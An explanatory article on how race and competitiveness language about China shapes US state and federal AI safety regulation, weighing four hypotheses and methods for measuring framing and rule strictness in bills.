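# Race and competitiveness language in routine AI regulation and its effect on safety rules

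## What race framing is and how it entered AI policy

Race framing means describing AI policy as a contest that a country, region or firm can win or lose, usually against China. In the United States it took hold around 2017, in arguments about military and economic power, and it has since become common in disputes over ordinary regulation. One example is the dispute over New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Common Dreams reported that the bill would make large AI firms publish safety protocols against serious misuse of their technology, such as the creation of biological weapons. Firms would also have to disclose serious incidents or face civil penalties. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political spending group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced a campaign against Alex Bores, a state legislator and congressional candidate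 who had sponsored the bill. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, the group's two heads said that state laws of this kind would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership".

New York enacted the RAISE Act anyway, becoming the second state to put new requirements on developers of advanced models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the act aligns with existing rules.

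Cases like this one raise two questions. The first is how the language of national strategy reaches a state bill about safety protocols. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of policies, or of ways of describing them, from one jurisdiction to another. The second is whether safety duties end up weaker where that language is present. This is much harder to answer, because the people who talk about the race often have other means of persuasion. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that Leading the Future planned to spend over $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections, and a legislator who softens a bill may be more worried about that money than about China. Lobbying is then a confounder, a third factor that could produce both the race framing and the weaker rule.

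### Race framing, competitiveness language and risk provisions

The 2025 AI Action Plan, on the White House website, opens with pure race framing: "America is in a race to achieve global dominance". Competitiveness language is milder, economic wording about investment, innovation, growth or the burden on firms, with or without a named rival. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used it in March 2026, in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). He said the administration wanted an environment "where innovators have certainty" about how they can develop products, and didn't mention a rival or a race to win.

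A risk provision is a binding duty meant to prevent or reveal harm, such as testing, an audit, incident reporting, an impact assessment or a penalty. Utah's House Bill 286, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), had several. It would have required developers of certain models to publish and carry out safety and child protection plans, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

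Race language and competitiveness language overlap. The R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* has a purely economic title, but the article warns of lost competitiveness "especially against China". Any count of such language will depend on how the researcher classifies texts like this one.

Race framing also tends to arrive bundled with two other arguments, and the three have different implications for safety rules.

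Rivalry with China is the broadest framing. If the United States loses by slowing down, any costly duty is suspect, whether a state or Congress imposes it. Competition for investment between states or regions is narrower, since it concerns where firms put their offices and jobs. Leading the Future also made this argument when it said that Bores's bill would "handcuff" New York's ability to lead on AI jobs. That claim does not depend on rivalry with China. Governors have reasoned similarly. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that governors vetoed or otherwise derailed earlier, wide-ranging state bills because they thought them too onerous for the industry's development.

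The complaint about a patchwork is about differences between rules, not how strict they are, so people who want more regulation make it too. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, told NPR that one federal standard is better than fifty state ones, but also called the White House's proposed standard insufficient. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, also dislikes a patchwork but wants states to keep their power to legislate until a strong federal law exists. Either a strict national law or states copying one another's laws, as New York partly did, would resolve the complaint. A study that counts every mention of a patchwork as race framing will therefore misclassify some advocates of stronger safety rules as opponents.

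Politicians often combine the arguments. In a November 2025 post quoted in StateScoop's *States are racing to legislate AI as the tech outpaces federal action*, President Trump called for a single federal standard instead of fifty state regimes and wrote that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". He did not explain in the post why differences between state laws would slow American firms enough for China to catch up.

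### How the race entered national policy

Accounts of race framing in AI policy usually start in July 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030. American technology and defense circles noticed at once, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article.

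An academic warning came almost as fast. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the race narrative from an actual competitive race and considered the dangers of both, including an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. They acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced its ambitions. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics, and later critics have built on its concern. It offers a hypothesis about incentives, written when there were few AI rules to weaken. The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) add the worry that the framing can become self-fulfilling by narrowing the choices governments think they have.

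Companies began to use the argument against regulation in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that American firms would "fall behind Chinese competitors" if the law held back their work on technologies like facial recognition. Transformer's article, written by a critic of the narrative, collects many later examples. They show that firms made the argument, often while seeking contracts or lighter rules, but not that it changed any particular rule.

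For several years race framing in Washington mostly supported more government action. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that the country was not sufficiently prepared for Chinese competition. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his new term in January 2025. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited the same rivalry in defending the decision, saying the old order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own. The two administrations used the same premise to justify nearly opposite policies, so race framing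 alone does not determine whether a government will add rules or remove them.

National strategies from this period are the subject of a study by Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter in the journal *Geopolitics*, which their research group introduced in PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* The data were 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. In a German summary, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, explain that they compared the papers on four features:

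- **Payoffs.** An arms race is zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. The strategies waver between that logic and the idea that everyone can gain from cooperation. The American papers lean towards relative advantage and the European ones, with exceptions, towards shared rules.
- **Actors.** In an arms race, states act as single units. Here they present themselves as managers of networks of firms, ministries and universities.
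- **Motives.** Security is mixed with economic growth and national status.
- **The technology.** AI appears only occasionally as a weapon. More often it is a key technology for the whole economy, with its exact meaning left open.

Schmid and colleagues conclude that "arms race" is the wrong name and propose "geopolitical innovation race", a struggle for technological supremacy among networks that also cooperate. The strategies they studied mix race framing and competitiveness language in varying proportions, which supports keeping the two apart. The strategies also offer a little evidence about safety duties, because the American papers stress removing barriers to innovation, while the European ones stress regulation and liability over the whole life of an AI system. A government can evidently see itself in a technological contest and still plan to regulate. But the study did not rate how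 strict any rule was, and the strategy papers quoted in the summary date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and most of the state laws now in dispute.

### From national strategy to state laws

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which Transformer describes as the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release. Andreessen Horowitz used an argument about national power against this state testing requirement, paying for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

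Congress took up the same argument in 2025 in a debate over preemption, which is when a higher level of government overrides or blocks the laws of a lower one. The House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In a June paper, the Senate Commerce Committee defended the moratorium by citing an "unworkable patchwork" of state laws and the danger of the United States "ceding its dominance in the global AI race to China". The Senate voted in July to remove the moratorium. Days later, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) observed in *The State of State AI Law* that state legislators now saw a chance to shape AI governance beyond their borders.

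The administration released its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", on July 23. According to Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, the plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its measures include removing regulatory barriers, speeding up government purchasing of AI and discouraging state AI rules. In its comments before the plan appeared, OpenAI had tied each of its proposals to China.

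A second attempt at a moratorium failed in Congress late in 2025, and on December 11 Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order argues that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy," that companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win, and that state regulation stands in the way. It makes three complaints about state laws: they create fifty regimes that are hard for start-ups to comply with, they push ideological bias into models (Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination is the only one named), and they sometimes reach beyond state borders. The race is the order's reason for urgency, but none of the three complaints depends on competition with China.

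Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the commerce secretary to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. He also told White House advisers to draft a federal law preempting conflicting state rules, except otherwise lawful rules on child safety, data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchasing and use of AI.

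The White House first applied this pressure in Utah. On February 12, 2026, its one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), called the transparency bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's "AI Agenda". The bill died, and a child safety advocate quoted in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) blamed the memo. Fifty Republican state lawmakers had by then written to Trump in protest. The memo does not mention China or a race. If the advocate is right, the White House stopped the bill's risk provisions without using race framing in the memo, although that framing was central to the policy behind it.

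Even so, Levy found in June 2026 that states were increasingly passing AI laws, though the bills were narrower than before. That month, a bipartisan House proposal called for preempting state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In November, the National Governors Association asked for federal rules on national risks and room for states to protect consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the Democrats' midterm victory, though a federal standard could follow.

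Trump's tone had changed somewhat by then. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", on condition that they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. That condition is race framing again, now attached to a limited acceptance of safety measures. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) discussed in *What's In A Name?*, came between the two remarks, on September 29. Six companies have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These commitments are voluntary, so they are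 not risk provisions in the sense used here, even where they cover the same subjects.

### The documents and their authors

Evidence about the effect of race framing comes from several kinds of official text, and their authors have different reasons for mentioning a race.

| Document | Who writes it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Legislators and their staff, sometimes from a draft by an outside group | Proposes a law; its operative text creates duties, rights and penalties |
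| Findings clause | The sponsors of the bill | States the reasons for the law and imposes no duties |
| Consultation | Officials ask the questions; companies, campaign groups and citizens answer | Gathers views before a government settles a plan or rule |
| Regulatory impact statement | Officials in the department or agency that proposes the rule | Estimates the costs and benefits of the rule and its alternatives |
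| Purchasing memo | A central budget or procurement office | Tells agencies what to require when they buy AI |
| Sector guidance | The regulator of one field, such as medicine or finance | Explains how existing rules apply to AI in that field |

A bill's sponsor can mention China in a findings clause to win votes without changing any of the bill's duties. An official who lists lost competitiveness as a cost in an impact statement may affect a rule more, in plainer language. The December 2025 order also separates reasons from instructions. All of its references to a race are in the first section, which states the order's purpose. The sections that set up the task force and restrict the broadband money refer instead to "onerous" laws and conflict with federal policy.

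## Why race framing might weaken safety rules, and why it might not

A bill that opens by describing a race against China may impose weaker duties than it would have without that opening. There are four main hypotheses about the connection. The first is that race framing makes every safety duty look like an advantage for a rival, so legislators cut duties they would otherwise have kept. The second is that foreign rivals really are close, and lighter rules are a sensible response. The third is that lobbying, party politics or legal risk determines how strict a rule is, and politicians add the race as a public reason. The fourth is that the framing strengthens duties about weapons and security but weakens those about discrimination and transparency. Several of these could be true of the same bill.

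### Safety duties as lost ground

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the fullest version of the lost ground hypothesis. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Legislators normally have several reasonable options when they write a rule. Abiri argues that once they equate leadership in AI with national security, they see only a choice between survival and defeat, and leniency becomes the only patriotic option. On this view, an audit that takes a month gives China a month to gain ground, whatever the audit might find. Officials who reason this way may still intend to regulate eventually, with a plan to "win first, tidy up later".

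Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, predicted in 2023 that race language might be acceptable in a national strategy but would cause trouble once governments had to put concrete measures in place, because states might sidestep ethical principles when an advantage seemed urgent enough. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that a race makes speed the priority and makes information about risks politically sensitive to share. If so, disclosure duties would probably be among the first rules to weaken. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "regulatory chill" that has spread from the United States to the European Union.

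Abiri accepts national security as the goal and doesn't dispute the race metaphor, but asks whether the sacrifice would achieve that goal. It would do so only if three assumptions hold.

The first claim is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. People who believe this point to the cost of data centers, export controls on chips, and the difficulty customers would have switching to another company's model. Abiri answers with figures from Stanford's AI Index. On a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, though leading models were by then scoring near the top of that test, so it could hardly have shown a large gap. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten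 times China's AI computing capacity and, in 2024, nearly twelve times its private investment. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, open publication, and researchers changing jobs.

Newer measurements disagree about the size of the gap between American and Chinese models, but all put it at less than a year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. In cybersecurity tests,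 however, Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, although CAISI based its preliminary cyber score for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who has left his White House post but still advises Trump, put the American lead at a similar six to nine months in June and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation. Sacks sees a short lead as easy to lose, while Abiri considers it too short to justify a permanent risk. They disagree about what a country could do with six months, which model rankings can't settle. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year's superiority brought decisive strategic benefits.

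The Regulation Sacrifice also assumes that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter. Abiri disputes this with two analogies. British financial firms in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new products, raised 15% more funding, and the median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both analogies are weaker than Abiri suggests. A sandbox helps firms through existing rules and is hardly an extra burden. Faster drug reviews show that a well-run approval system is better than a slow one, but not that requiring approval slows companies only a little compared with requiring none. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence from AI regulation, but the 57% who named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth were talking about digital assets.

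Abiri admits that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Relative delay also matters in a race, and Chinese firms face delays too. Baidu waited about six months for a mandatory security assessment of its chatbot. The evidence fits Abiri's more modest conclusion that the design of rules matters more than whether they exist, but it doesn't show that any particular audit or testing duty is cheap.

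Finally, the argument for racing holds only if the lead makes the country safer on balance. Abiri considers disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, biological weapons over one to three years, and systems that match or exceed human abilities after that. In each period the proposed protections depend on regulation, such as labels that record where an image came from or screening of models for dangerous biological capabilities. The best reply is that democracies must reach the most powerful systems first, so that authoritarian states can't use them to impose their values. Abiri answers that a rival can copy what the winner builds, as the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model suggests. That is a good objection to a careless race, but a weaker one to a policy that removes most other duties while requiring companies to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

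If Abiri is right about all three assumptions, the Regulation Sacrifice is a bad bargain, but the lost ground hypothesis also needs evidence that legislators believe in the bargain and cut duties because of it. For this, Abiri relies mostly on quotations from politicians and companies, and doesn't compare rules written with and without race framing. The simplest version of the hypothesis, in which race talk stops regulation altogether, is wrong, since Levy found states passing more AI laws after Trump warned them.

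### Lighter rules as a response to real competition

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argued for lighter rules in 2025 when he announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The strongest form of the argument is that the right amount of regulation depends on how close the competition is. A country with a ten-year lead can keep it despite slow approvals, but one with a six-month lead perhaps can't. An American safety duty also protects fewer people if customers move to a foreign model that it doesn't cover. This is a practical concern because Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 with open weights, which would let companies and governments run it on their own systems.

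Sacks said that Kimi K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation, but others blamed different policies. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, while Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, questioned a trillion dollars of American spending. If Khosla is right, cutting safety duties would do little to restore the lead.

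Sacks does want to discipline AI companies, and in September 2026 he argued for doing so through product liability, under which courts make a company pay after its product causes harm, rather than through government approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe's own strict liability rules start on December 9. In an interview the same month, Sacks said developers were responsible for the safety of their technology and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). A researcher who counts only tests and audits would record a switch to liability as deregulation, even if companies took just as much care under it.

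The R Street Institute gives no dollar estimate of the cost of complying with state laws and offers mostly counts instead. In July 2025, more than 1,000 AI-related state and local measures were pending, over 240 of them in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois. A survey of state proposals in 2024 found 57 definitions of AI. These figures measure legislative activity, and a company spends little on a pending bill beyond paying lawyers to follow it.

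R Street's better evidence comes from Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, who signed his state's law on algorithmic discrimination while warning that it would "create a complex compliance regime". Polis was describing the law's actual duties, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of a law he was signing. R Street also points to the 1990s, when Congress overrode conflicting state rules on telecommunications and internet taxes. Online commerce then grew enormously, though it might have done so anyway.

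The disagreement over small firms comes closest to being testable. R Street fears that start-ups will struggle with contradictory mandates. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) answers that California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, as drafted in June 2025, applied only to companies spending over $100 million on training runs. Few start-ups spend that much, and those that do can probably afford to write a safety plan.

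In October 2026, Sacks raised a more specific objection to a draft bill written by the AI company Anthropic. The draft treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system, and Sacks predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The objection is fair, because more firms will cross a fixed threshold measured in operations as computing gets cheaper. A threshold measured in dollars is less exposed to that problem. Legislators could change the threshold without agreeing about China.

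Under the real competition hypothesis, race framing and lighter rules can appear together because competition causes both. Competition would then be a confounder, like lobbying, but harder to measure because officials learn about it partly from people who use race framing.

### Race framing as decoration

Companies have wanted lighter rules in many industries that had no race with China. The decoration hypothesis, which builds on this pattern, is that firms would use a different slogan to ask legislators for the same changes if the race were not in the debate.

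The wide use of race framing supports this view. An article on the legal site Lawfare quotes both Cruz and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, who warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Abiri finds both parties committed to beating China. Republicans warn against overreach, while Democrats argue that good guardrails can support American leadership. If nearly everyone accepts the premise, it can't explain why some of them write stricter bills than others, though party might.

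AI companies also use race language, but they don't always draw the same conclusion about regulation. In its 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of a patchwork of state rules. In its own comments, Anthropic also supported American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to deployment, but it called for federal agencies that could quickly assess any powerful AI system. By October 2026, Anthropic had its own safety bill circulating in Congress.

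Legal risk could weaken safety rules even without race framing. A state legislature that fears the lawsuits and funding cuts threatened in the December 2025 executive order might narrow a bill on its lawyers' advice, but cite American leadership in the findings clause because it sounds better. Officials can also apply political pressure without race framing, as the White House did in its memo on Utah's bill.

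Abiri partly agrees, writing that technology companies amplify fears of competition to keep their freedom from oversight. But the article adds that self-interest can't explain why policymakers who sincerely want security find the argument convincing. It suggests a psychological cause, the tendency to see situations as more zero-sum than they are.

Companies that pay to spread race framing also presumably expect it to have some effect, though they may misjudge how much. Supporters of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand", and a trade group and a lobbyist made similar arguments. The framing could also help lobbying succeed by giving legislators a reason they can state publicly. A legislator can't easily tell voters that she dropped an audit requirement because a donor disliked it, but she can say she did it to keep America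 ahead. In that case both the lobbying and the framing were necessary, and it's a mistake to ask which of them weakened the bill. Where the two almost always occur together, comparing bills can't separate their effects.

### A change in the risks that rules cover

Race framing might favor some duties over others, rather than making rules stricter or looser overall, as the hypotheses so far assume. Protecting model weights takes a developer time, but it also keeps a rival from catching up by stealing them. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons fits easily into an argument about national security. Duties to check hiring software for discrimination, or to tell consumers that a machine made a decision about them, have no such connection to national security.

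The companies' comments on the Action Plan showed some of this selectivity. Google asked Congress to replace state laws on frontier models with a national framework "focused on protecting national security". OpenAI objected to burdensome state rules but wanted the government to share classified intelligence about threats. China was similarly selective in 2023, when it dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI but kept security assessments and content controls.

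Two proposals in Congress in 2026 fit the pattern better. One, the bipartisan Great American AI Act in the House, would preempt state laws for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it, while a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

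The Senate proposal goes further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a duty of care that would require AI developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Cruz, who had warned against European-style regulation, was now helping to write a power to keep products off the market, though for a narrow set of dangers. He described the talks as concerning biological and nuclear threats.

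This is suggestive, but the senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They may also have become more worried about biological weapons for reasons unrelated to China. The changed coverage hypothesis predicts a bill that covers catastrophic risks and overrides everything else, but a senator who thought catastrophes were worse than biased hiring software would write the same bill.

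Some duties are also hard to classify. The protocols that the RAISE Act requires companies to publish fall under both transparency and weapons, so a researcher who counts them in only one category could make the predicted shift appear when it isn't real, or hide it when it is.

### A small model of the regulator's choice

A simple model makes the differences between the hypotheses clearer. Suppose a regulator chooses a level of stringency *s*, from 0 for no duties to 10 for the strictest rule anyone has proposed, so as to maximize

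*B*(*s*) − *w* × *C*(*s*)

Here *B* is the harm avoided, *C* is the cost to industry and *w* is the weight the regulator puts on competitiveness. The numbers below are invented.

Let *B*(*s*) = 10*s* − *s*²/2, so the first few duties prevent a lot of harm and later ones prevent less. Let *C*(*s*) = 4*s*, so each duty costs industry 4 units. The regulator should add duties until the harm prevented by the next one equals its weighted cost, which happens when 10 − *s* = 4*w*. With *w* = 1, the best choice is *s* = 6.

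| Invented case | Weight *w* | Cost per step, as the regulator sees it | Other change | Chosen *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 4 | None | 6 |
| More weight on competitiveness | 1.5 | 4 | None | 4 |
| Inflated cost | 1 | 6 | None | 4 |
| Lobbying | 1 | 4 | Regulator loses 2 units of political support per step | 4 |
| More weight on competitiveness, with security counted | 1.5 | 4 | Each step adds 3 units of security benefit | 7 |

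Each of three different causes lowers stringency from 6 to 4 and the harm avoided from 42 units to 32. The final rule is the same in each case, so researchers can't tell from it alone which cause lowered the stringency. They need other documents, such as the official cost estimate or the record of who asked for what.

In the model, a rise in *w* from 1 to 1.5 is consistent with both the lost ground and real competition hypotheses, and the arithmetic cannot distinguish between them. They differ on whether the higher weight is justified. If foreign rivals really have made each unit of industry cost more damaging to the country, 1.5 is the correct weight and 4 is the correct rule. If the rise comes only from rhetoric, the regulator has given up useful protection.

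The last case explains how race framing could make a rule stricter. The framing leads the regulator to care more about competitiveness but also to count security as a benefit of the rule, and the second effect is larger. The regulator might instead set security and discrimination duties separately, both starting at 6, with only the security duties gaining the extra benefit. Security duties would then rise to 7 and discrimination duties would fall to 4. A researcher who added the two scores would see a drop from 12 to 11 and might report that race framing had almost no effect.

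In the simple model's terms, tougher competition doesn't always justify a lower *s*. Abiri cites a model of several competing jurisdictions by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime, in which minimal regulation is never best for consumers and strict regulation is best when foreign competition is strong. The assumption that even mild rules reduce harm can also fail. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a company that builds a general-purpose system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses and share the revenue with the company. Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialists can make the final product less safe, while stronger and better-placed rules avoid this. A compromise that weakens a bill and moves its duties onto downstream firms could therefore be worse than no bill.

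### What each hypothesis predicts in documents

| Hypothesis | What documents should show if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ground | Duties of every kind weaken after race framing enters the debate, even where lobbying, party control and legal threats stay the same | Bills with and without race framing are equally strict once those other factors are similar |
| Real competition | Officials cut duties that they can show to be costly, mostly in markets with strong foreign rivals, and keep the cheap ones or replace approval with liability | Officials cut cheap duties, give no evidence of cost, or make the same cuts where no foreign rival exists |
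| Decoration | Cuts follow company requests, changes of party control or threats of litigation, whether or not anyone mentions a race | Under similar lobbying, party control and legal risk, rules weaken only where race framing is present |
| Changed coverage | Duties on weapons, model theft and security grow while those on discrimination and consumer transparency shrink, so total stringency may hardly move | All kinds of duty rise or fall together |

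## How text analysis measures framing and the strength of a rule

To test these hypotheses, a researcher needs to score each bill on how much race framing it contains and how demanding its duties are. Ideally, different people assign the two scores, because someone who has just read three paragraphs about beating China may score the audit clause that follows lower than it deserves.

The analysis starts with a list of bills. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, used keywords to select 1,804 state and federal bills. About 30% of them concern task forces. A bill that only sets up a task force places no duties on companies that could be weakened, so it belongs in a separate group. Legislators also copy from one another and from outside drafts. Seven state bills, for example, resemble a template reportedly promoted by the human resources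 company Workday. Recorded Future News had identified six of them, and Pham and colleagues found the seventh, in Oklahoma. Because these bills are closer to one decision than to seven, a statistical test that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of its results.

### Measuring race framing

The simplest method is to count words from a list, such as "race", "China", "dominance" and "leadership", and report how often they appear per 1,000 words of the bill.

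In AI bills, "race" often means ethnicity. Bills against algorithmic discrimination list race alongside sex, religion and disability, sometimes a dozen times, so a simple word count would rank the bills with the most civil rights duties among those most focused on competition with China. "Leadership" may refer to an agency's managers, and "competitive" to a type of grant. Searching for longer phrases such as "race with adversaries" avoids these mistakes but misses statements such as a sponsor's warning that the state must not fall behind.

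Many bills also have no findings clause. Their framing score will usually be zero, but only because the drafter had no place to put the argument. A researcher should record "no findings clause" separately from "findings clause without race framing", and look for the sponsor's reasons in speeches and hearings.

A topic model sorts passages into groups by their vocabulary, without a word list, and the researcher then reads samples and names the groups. This works well for finding out what thousands of bills are about, but race framing may take up only two sentences of a bill, too little to form its own group. Small collections are also a problem. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), which covers AI strategies from thirteen African countries and the African Union, does not use topic models because its documents were too few and varied too much in length, genre and language.

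In the third method, a language model labels each passage using written definitions of race framing and competitiveness language. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, applied a two-stage version to 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments. A broad word list picked out 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then identified 5,317 that linked AI to work. The list was broad because the second stage could discard irrelevant speeches but couldn't recover missed ones. Chueri and Törnberg withheld the speaker's party and their own hypotheses from the model, and they kept an excerpt supporting each label so that a person could check it. The same design would suit race framing, since the model could discard passages where "race" appears only in a list of protected characteristics.

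### Checking the labels against human coders

In *Text as Data*, the standard reference on automated analysis of political texts, Grimmer and Stewart (2013) argue that such methods extend human reading but can't replace it, and that researchers must validate them again for each new problem. In practice, two people code the same sample by hand, settle their disagreements, and compare the result with the machine's labels.

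Simple percentage agreement is a poor test, because two coders who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "yes". Suppose two coders read 200 passages. Both find race framing in 30, neither finds it in 150, and they split on 20, ten each way. They agree on 90% of passages. Each said "yes" 20% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. Now suppose each coder finds race framing in four passages, with no overlap. They still agree on 96% of passages, but kappa is slightly below zero because they have no shared idea of what race framing is.

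A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually regard anything above about 0.8 as very good. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, reached 0.86 on 49 policy documents, but only after two of them had developed the codebook over six rounds on 31 of the documents. In Chueri and Törnberg's study, the model and the lead human coder had a kappa of 0.947 on whether a speech was relevant. On 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, the kappa against a second coder was 0.679. Borderline cases would matter a lot in a study of race framing, because bills often move from "innovation" to "leadership" to "winning" within a paragraph.

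For ordered scores, such as stringency from 1 to 5, researchers measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) used one to compare language models with legal experts on whether AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.775, but it scored 42.5% of cases higher than the median expert and 5% lower. Rewording the prompt to make the model harsher reduced its average overestimate from 0.46 points to 0.13, but also lowered its kappa to 0.722. Subtracting the score of one version of a bill from another's would cancel out a constant overestimate, but not one that is larger for vague bills.

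Even high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. For tasks about ideology and framing, the rate passed 65% in some set-ups. Most mistakes were missed effects, but a researcher who chose among models and a few paraphrased prompts could also produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no real effect behind them. Current models are better, which should help somewhat, but a model's accuracy accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Results near the threshold of statistical significance were the least reliable.

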